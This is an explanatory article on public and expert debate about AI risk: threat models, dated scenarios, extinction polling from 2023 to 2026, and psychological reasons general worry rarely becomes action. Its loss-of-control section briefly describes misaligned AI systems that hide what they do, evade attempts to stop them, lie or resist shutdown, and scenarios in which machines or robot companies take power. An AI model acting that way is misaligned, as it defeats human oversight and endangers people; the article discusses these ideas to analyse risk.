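# Public and Expert Debate on AI Risk: General Worry and Specific Scenarios

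## What do people mean by AI risk, and what is a scenario?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. People use the phrase for harms ranging from a forged video or a lost job to the death of everyone on Earth, so two people who say they worry about AI risk may be thinking of different things. A scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of specific events, with actors, causes and usually dates. Some researchers write scenarios because people learn little from the phrase "AI risk" about what would happen.

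### The harms that the phrase covers

Some of the harm has already happened. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a chatbot invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, collects evidence of such harm. It cites one study in which language models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Evidence up to December 2025 showed no effect on total employment, but there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

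Fraud is also misuse by people, but that term usually refers to larger harms. Criminal groups and state-associated hackers already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Some commentators see misuse as the whole problem. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries much less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill other people.

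Loss of control is a different kind of harm because no human has to intend it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would happen if three conditions held together: the systems had the capability to undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do and evading attempts to stop them; they had a propensity to use that capability harmfully; and people deployed them somewhere that gave them the access to do so. Much of the dispute is about propensity, usually discussed as misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system might lie or resist shutdown because doing so helps it finish its task. The most extreme loss-of-control scenarios usually assume superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans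 at nearly every intellectual task. Assessments of AI capabilities go out of date quickly, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant ones, though not at the level that loss of control would require.

Humans could also lose their influence without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Workers earn wages and spend them, and governments need taxpayers. If machines do the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since the companies that gain can spend their money on shaping policy and opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*,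 objects that such accounts include the feedback that speeds up the decline but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as political mobilisation and open conflict. Which view is right depends largely on whether people would organise while their labour still gave them leverage, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term describes how bad the outcome is, whatever the cause, so a pathogen built by terrorists, a runaway AI system and humanity's gradual decline into irrelevance could all qualify. It also covers outcomes that many people would not consider equally bad. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, questioned the bracketed phrase in that title, asking what is similarly bad to human extinction.

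### One claim in five forms

"AI could kill us all" can express a feeling, an estimate or a prediction, and the relevant evidence depends on which is meant. The table restates the claim in five ways. The last row summarizes a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a paper written to answer the question "But how?"

| Form | The claim in that form |
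|---|---|
| Worry | I am afraid that AI will kill us all. |
| Probability | There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036. |
| Argument | People will build machines more capable than themselves, the machines will have goals that nobody intended, and pursuing those goals will use up what people need to live. |
| Threat model | Machines that earn and spend money outbid people for land and energy until people cannot feed themselves. |
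| Dated scenario | Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Solar panels replace farmland, and within a few years of the end of farming most people starve. |

A worry describes the person who has it, so facts about AI can ease the worry but can't show it to be false. Pollsters can usefully count and rank worries. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed had put existential risk first. But worries also depend on which arguments people have read. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that climate change was until recently his "anxiety of choice", partly because he was reluctant to read the arguments about AI at all.

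People also put a probability on AI risk so that they can compare it with other dangers. The common shorthand is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give it without saying which catastrophe they mean or by when. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the probability at 10% to 20% but says that any such number is a wild guess.

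Surveys support Hinton's point. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers one of three similar questions about extinction, and published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The first question already covers that possibility, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, yet the median answer was 10%. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain a little of the gap, but an estimate that doubles when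 the question narrows is a poor measure of the actual risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, and argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat.

Events will hardly settle who is right either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasts of lesser harms are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts predict cybercrime losses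 by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly, and people do at least tally those losses.

A critic can dispute the reasons in an argument one at a time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the best-known premise about resources, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that human beings consist of useful atoms and depend on many more local resources, so "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". This premise answers people who ask why a machine would be hostile, because it doesn't require an AI to hate humans. When Gowers debated the subject in January 2025, the main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Bostrom's premise doesn't answer that objection, because a system that wants nothing has no use for the atoms. Evidence that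 very capable systems reliably do what their makers intend would count against the argument, and so would a lasting halt in progress short of superintelligence.

A threat model describes who or what causes the harm, and how. Critch and Tsimerman sort all cases in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The resource argument fits at least two of the resulting five classes. A single misaligned system might kill people deliberately for the resources they use, or a whole economy of machines might price them out of food without anyone, human or machine, intending to kill. Benthall makes a related point with a formula from ordinary risk analysis, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability (*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*). The formula needs a hazard that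 can be measured, such as machines buying up farmland. If the hazard is just "AI" and the exposure is every human life, there is nothing to measure. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has taken a stable share of about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and in their model that share falls towards zero. If AI takes over most office work and the share doesn't fall, that would be evidence against the model.

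A dated scenario adds the order and timing of events. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and eventually make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on the streets of big cities, which anyone could check by counting. Each added detail is another way for the scenario to be wrong, but a missed date is much weaker evidence against the threat model than against the timetable, because the threat model could still come true in 2045.

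### What makes a scenario specific

A scenario is specific, rather than just vivid, when it includes an actor, a mechanism, a date, signs that an outsider could observe, and a point at which someone could intervene. The farmland story has most of these. Its actors are legislatures, which make robots legal persons, and the robots, which go on to earn, buy and hold office. The mechanism is the conversion of fields to solar panels once machines are better customers than humans. The dates run from 2026 to 2030 and then become vague. An observer could watch for the first law that grants a robot rights, or for share prices that rise while households get poorer. People would have to intervene before humans became a minority of the electorate, but Critch and Tsimerman do not say how, because they chose to leave solutions out of the paper.

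The point of intervention depends on who the actor is. In another of their stories, robotics companies grow strong enough to defend themselves and then fight their own governments, until one company releases a pathogen for which only its own staff have the vaccine. The chance to act comes years earlier, while legislatures are failing to agree on rules for companies with private robot fleets. A ban on robots owning property would not prevent this outcome.

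A novel can contain all five particulars, so the kind of text depends on what the writer claims for it. A scenario forecast is a single scenario that its authors offer as their best guess. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) name predictive accuracy as their goal, while granting that they depict one of many possible futures. The title has still misled people. At publication, 2027 was the group's modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Their median years, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode if the remaining probability is spread over the decades after 2027.

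Scenario planning compares several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, to prepare for any of them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends the method for AI policy, gives an example with three possibilities for when AGI arrives (in about 5 years, in about 20, or business as usual) and three for how hard it is to make AI safe. Together these make nine scenarios in which to test a policy. One team that the group discusses chose 14 features of the future, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios, and used a survey of experts to reduce them to four. Governments and international bodies also use scenario planning, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

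Novelists don't claim that the events in their books are likely, or even possible, so nobody faults a novel set in a particular year when that year passes without them. Critch and Tsimerman's stories fall somewhere between fiction and forecast. They present their events as possibilities that people can still avoid, so the absence of robots on the street in 2027 would not make them failed predictions.

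### From 2014 to September 2026

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument about goals and resources the form in which most people now know it. In a survey from around that time, republished as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), experts gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of human-level AI, and a 31% chance that this development would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The survey labelled its worst option an existential catastrophe but did not specify how one would come about.

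On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other society-wide risks. The signatories listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the Turing Award winners Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The statement gives no cause, probability or date for extinction, so people who disagreed about all of those could still sign.

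Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and instead wrote a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, with dated events and two endings. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Then, on 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. Extinction was now mainstream news, and reporters had to explain how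 it could happen. The day after Coxon resigned, Scribner's explainer for the news site Axios described two broad paths, in which people either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

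## How worried is the public, and about what?

Pollsters measure public concern about AI by asking people how worried they are, how likely they think some harm is, or how much AI matters to them compared with other issues (salience). American polls in 2026 found that most people were worried, that a sizeable minority thought human extinction likely, and that very few put AI near the top of their concerns.

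### Likely, but not a top issue

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

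In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That last group may still care a good deal about AI, since voters with only two choices may pick prices and healthcare. But any link between thinking extinction likely and ranking AI highly is weak. The poll's figures imply that roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, against 5% or 6% of everyone else, though rounding could shift those numbers a little. They also imply that about four in every six voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, and presumably had some other harm in mind.

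Gallup measures salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem, and counts more than one answer from each person. In the seven surveys up to July 2026 that Gallup (2026) tabulated, "advancement of computers/technology" never rose above 1%. In surveys from an overlapping or earlier period, 25% to 30% named the government or poor leadership. The technology category may miss some concern about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to a machine might answer "unemployment". Even so, few of the quarter of voters who expect AI to end humanity seem to name technology as the country's most important problem.

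### The polls after the September warnings

Several pollsters surveyed the public within days of the warnings from AI researchers and company leaders in September 2026. Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called that outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The first two groups total 37%, compared with the 27% of registered voters who had told The Argument in June that extinction was likely. These figures don't show a ten-point rise, because Public First offered different answers and surveyed all adults.

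Questions about worry produced larger numbers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

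Other pollsters asked about AI in general rather than extinction. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September and found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

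Answers to the questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year hardly changed after the warnings, so the warnings probably don't explain all this worry. The 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was a record, but it was up only three points from August, within the poll's margin of error. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53%. People had noticed the news, with 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents saying they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. Perhaps the warnings changed people's views on human survival but not their views on AI in everyday life. Testing that would require an extinction question asked in the same words just before and just after 8 September.

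AI was not near the top of Americans' concerns before the 2026 midterm elections. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), based on a poll from 2 to 5 October, found that inflation had been the top issue for four years and was more important to Americans than ever. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on 29 October, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. The day before the elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

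Almost two months after the warnings, more voters still worried about AI than ranked it as a top issue. It is uncertain whether that gap had narrowed. The share of voters who put AI in their top two issues could have doubled from 6% to 12% without changing which issues led, and one pollster's ranking can't be compared directly with another's percentage. The Argument could find out cheaply by asking a similar sample the same two questions again.

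### How opinion has changed since 2023

Worry about extinction first fell and then rose, at least on the left. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, 43% did. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a very similar question put to 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. AI systems improved greatly over those 20 months, so worry does not just follow what the technology can do.

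The later rise in concern occurred among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Over the same period, concern among conservatives, who had been slightly more worried than liberals, went from 45% to 44%.

This partisan division seems recent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be confident that AI would act in the public interest (56% versus 45%). In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, measured 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. But between 18 and 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans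 considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 10 points in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most Trump voters therefore disagreed with the president, who has dismissed such warnings.

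Worry about jobs has also grown. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, who had been the least pessimistic, the share rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

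The best evidence on short-term change comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 people from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in the first wave. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change.

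Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, an increase with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 16.6 points. General opinion of AI stayed roughly the same. Both survey waves came before the September warnings.

### Britain and the rest of the world

Most polling on AI and extinction is American, but worry about AI has also grown elsewhere. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which YouGov published after the September warnings, reports a similar trend in Britain.

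A much wider survey, by Gallup, measured salience by asking about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The interviews took place between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), so they can't show any effect of the events of 2026. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy, work, governance and safety were the most common answers, and concludes that day-to-day experience shapes these answers more than external indicators do. In some countries, concern about AI may be counted under "work", but people evidently don't name AI as a leading problem in its own right.

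### Which harms come first

When given a list of harms, people mostly choose those close to ordinary life. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 64% named job loss. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have in 13 areas over ten years. Personal privacy and data security ranked worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online followed at 61% negative, then jobs at 58% and the accuracy of online news at 51%. Annenberg spread the 13 areas over two survey waves, so small differences in rank mean little. Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting AI to help and 16% expecting harm.

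Balara (2026) reported a similar order of concerns in an April 2026 Fox News poll of voters, in which 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts US job creation.

Annenberg's 13 areas did not include human survival, so respondents could not have ranked it first. A YouGov survey about technology in general did include it, and it ranked far down the list. In that survey, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

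In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Laws against misuse and methods for controlling AI agents are different policies, so a politician who treats "73% concerned about human survival" as a mandate for one of them could be addressing the main worry of only a minority.

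People also expect AI to harm the country more than it harms them. In the Fox News poll, 30% of voters thought AI hurts their own lives and 26% thought it helps, which is close to an even split. Annenberg found in its first wave that 29% of adults worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Since 30% of the sample wasn't working, that is about four in ten of those who were, but still well below the 58% of adults who expected AI to be bad for jobs overall. The gap is wider in Gallup's figures, which are 79% for the country's jobs and 27% for one's own.

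### How wording changes the result

Two polls from April 2023 show how much the measured level of worry about extinction from AI depends on the question. On 3 April, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. On 14 April, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, partly to see whether YouGov's result would hold up under different questions. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within a stated period. An estimated 9% thought this at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50.

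The two pollsters were measuring different things; opinion can't have collapsed in eleven days. A person can consistently be in YouGov's 46% and outside Rethink Priorities' 9%, since someone who gives human extinction a 2% chance has good reason to be concerned about it. The phrase "concerned about the possibility" also suggests that the possibility is worth being concerned about, while a question with a deadline makes people think about timing. When Rethink Priorities asked which of several threats was most likely to wipe out humanity, only about 4% picked AI, fewer than chose any of the four other specific threats.

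| Pollster and date | Respondents | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern about the possibility of AI ending the human race | 46% concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Jain for The Argument, May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction from AI, with no period reported | 27% likely |
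| Public First for Politico, September 2026, from The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, 17% almost certain |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Quinnipiac reports the highest figure in the table, and its wording is the easiest to agree with. "Could" and "potentially" weaken the claim, and so does "threaten", since humanity can survive a threat. A respondent who thinks AI will very probably be fine could still honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

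Headlines can also change how a poll result is understood. The 63% in the Politico poll combines three answers and includes the 26% of respondents who chose "moderate". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described this total as fear, although respondents had rated the size of a risk. The same answers could have supported a headline saying that five in six Americans do not think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity.

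Naming AI in a survey question may itself raise the share of people who express concern. AI is a technology, so concern that a technology will end the human race should be at least as common as concern that AI will. Yet YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology", compared with 46% concerned about AI in April 2023. YouGov ran the two surveys at different times, which could explain the difference, but AI researchers' median probability was also higher for a narrower extinction question than for a broader one.

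### What an answer about extinction shows about belief

In a YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and a quarter for an alien invasion. At least 32% must have given this answer for both nuclear weapons and an act of God, because the two figures add up to 132%. Since humanity can be wiped out only once, these respondents can't have meant that each cause was more likely than not, unless they would count a nuclear war as an act of God. By "somewhat likely" they probably meant something like "I can imagine it".

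That makes the answers poor evidence of anyone's p(doom), but they still show how people rank the risks. People consider AI a more likely killer than aliens and a much less likely one than nuclear war, and there is no obvious reason loose wording alone would produce that ranking. Comparisons over time are also still informative, provided the pollster keeps the wording fixed. For example, more liberals chose "concerned" in 2026 than in 2023, whatever they meant by it.

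Asking people what should be done about the risk is a better test of how firmly they believe in it, and the Politico poll allows a rough version of this test. In the poll, 48% of respondents said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said that development should continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity's existence, at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk and still did not choose the pause. Their answers need not be inconsistent, because some of them may doubt that a pause would work or fear that China would ignore it. But someone convinced that everyone might die would probably accept a considerable delay to medical research and better software.

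Low salience is weaker evidence against belief than it seems, because people can expect something terrible and still not vote on it, for instance if they don't think voting would change anything. So the 25% in The Argument's poll don't prove that the 27% were insincere, though they do show that politicians can't infer how people will vote from how worried they are.

Some of these opinions are also still forming. Annenberg asked the same people twice within four months about AI's impact on the US over ten years. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Many people therefore shifted, in both directions, though the total barely changed. Answers about extinction may well be less stable, since most people have had less occasion to think about it.

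Pollsters could learn more by asking respondents for the probability and date of an AI catastrophe, and how they think it would happen. The last question would be the most useful, because someone who pictures terrorists with an engineered virus and someone who pictures a runaway machine now give the same answer. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, made a similar complaint about support for a universal basic income. Voters say they would support one if AI caused mass unemployment, but nobody has told them whether it would be $15,000 a year or $50,000.

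## Why is general worry about AI hard to act on?

General worry about AI is hard to act on because it leaves people unsure whom to approach or what to ask for. People who fear that a new road will flood their village can object at a council meeting, but there is no such meeting for people who fear that AI will end humanity. Psychologists have also proposed reasons why people do little about dangers they believe in, but most of their evidence comes from charity, farming and health campaigns, and little from AI.

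### Explanations from psychology

In the late 1990s Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. In a 1998 experiment they asked students to describe everyday activities, such as reading a science fiction book, that would take place either the next day or the next year. Students tended to describe how they would do the next day's activity (turning pages) and why they would do the next year's (broadening their horizons). Psychologists later extended the theory to events that are far away, happen to other people or seem unlikely. Extinction from AI seems both distant in time and unlikely to many people, so they should find it hard to think about what anyone should do next week, even if they can easily think about how terrible extinction would be.

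The theory only partly fits AI. Scams and job losses are already close, and some researchers now think AI could cause human extinction within the next ten years. People may also act on dangers that feel distant. In a 2012 study of British adults, Alexa Spence and colleagues found that people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it, but those who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more willing to act. Distance may better explain why people's ideas about AI risk are vague than why they do nothing.

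The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In an experiment that Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein published in 2007, participants could donate some of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Participants who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the story.

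Human extinction would have about eight billion victims, but none can be identified yet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes this as a particular difficulty for existential risks, because stories about identifiable victims raise concern more than statistics do. Other AI harms do have identifiable victims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches over four years in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but few people looked up AI regulation then. Searches about regulation rose only in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot.

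But Slovic's donors were deciding whether to help strangers. Numbness to large numbers can't easily explain why people who believe a warning about extinction would neglect a danger to themselves and their own children.

Elke Weber has argued that people have a finite pool of worry, so a new worry displaces an old one. Weber and two colleagues saw this in 2004 among farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate, although the political situation had not changed. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a larger test. In 2023 a team that included Weber reported that people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about climate change, though they did pay less attention to it.

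The same seems to hold for AI. Concern about extinction rose among American liberals after 2023, while inflation remained the country's top issue. People evidently worried about both but gave inflation higher priority.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, describes how people respond to a frightening message. They first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they judge whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. Those who see a workable remedy try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

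An older experiment shows how much a usable remedy can matter. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening leaflets changed students' stated intentions more. Yet only about 3% of students got vaccinated without a campus map and advice on planning a visit, compared with 28% of those whose leaflet included them.

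Of the four explanations, Witte's probably fits extinction from AI best. A Yale student could walk to the clinic, but no individual can do much about superintelligence, and a national law might not bind developers elsewhere. Gowers's past reluctance to read the arguments about AI resembles the avoidance in Witte's model.

There is less evidence that fear backfires when people are offered no remedy. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, but they had some effect even without it, and the team found no circumstances in which they backfired. McQueen (2018), in *Wages of Fear*, argues that critics underrate frightening appeals about climate change and that appeals to hope also have dangers.

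Trippenbach and colleagues suggest further barriers, including people's wish to avoid thinking about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. They think the latter makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to most readers. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that either barrier applies to AI.

### No culprit, no alarm and too many requests

To act on a worry, people also need someone to hold responsible, and most accounts of extinction lack an obvious culprit. In a loss-of-control scenario, nobody intends the harm, and several companies could each cause it. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, tells fellow campaigners to treat the AI industry as the opponent and to choose issues rooted in people's lives. This advice can work in a dispute over wages, where the employer who installs the software can also remove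 it. It is harder to apply to misaligned superintelligence, because stopping one company leaves its competitors free to build the same thing.

People have not agreed on a warning sign either. The AI Now Institute (2025) complains that AGI has no clear definition or timescale, which makes claims about it hard to contest. The institute is criticizing the industry's promises, but the same vagueness hampers people who fear AGI. If nobody knows what would count as its arrival, no event can oblige a government to act. The alarm in September 2026 came from a resignation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned, and his warning drew 142 million views on X.

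General worry also leaves it unclear what to ask of a legislator. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* points out that people discussing AI policy mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence". Some expect systems that can do all human intellectual work, and others expect very good chatbots, so two constituents who ask for "regulation of AI" could want entirely different laws. Campaigners have proposed many measures, including a pause, a ban on superintelligence, compulsory testing and strict liability for developers. But a voter who is simply worried has no reason to prefer one measure to another, and a legislator who receives a thousand letters from worried voters can't tell which bill would satisfy them.

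### Two studies of what moves people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would move people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

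Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also scored well, and more consistently than any other theme. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

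This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures only relative appeal. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as worst. The scores don't measure how many more people would sign a petition about jobs than one about extinction, or whether anyone would sign either. The study also had no control group, so a message could come last and still persuade people.

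Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower its average. This happened with mental health, where a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality did very badly. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero. The existential risk messages may also have been poor examples, though it would be unlikely for all three to be.

The ranking is also in tension with the team's own focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked political action to the threat to their own work, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is typical, the theme that people find most compelling may lead more of them to take classes than to write to Congress.

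The authors have an interest in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. The paper openly argues for mobilising people over everyday harms so that governments adopt rules that also reduce catastrophic ones. The authors say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they weren't trying to belittle that danger. But the test supports the strategy they recommend, and a team without a strategy to promote might have written different messages.

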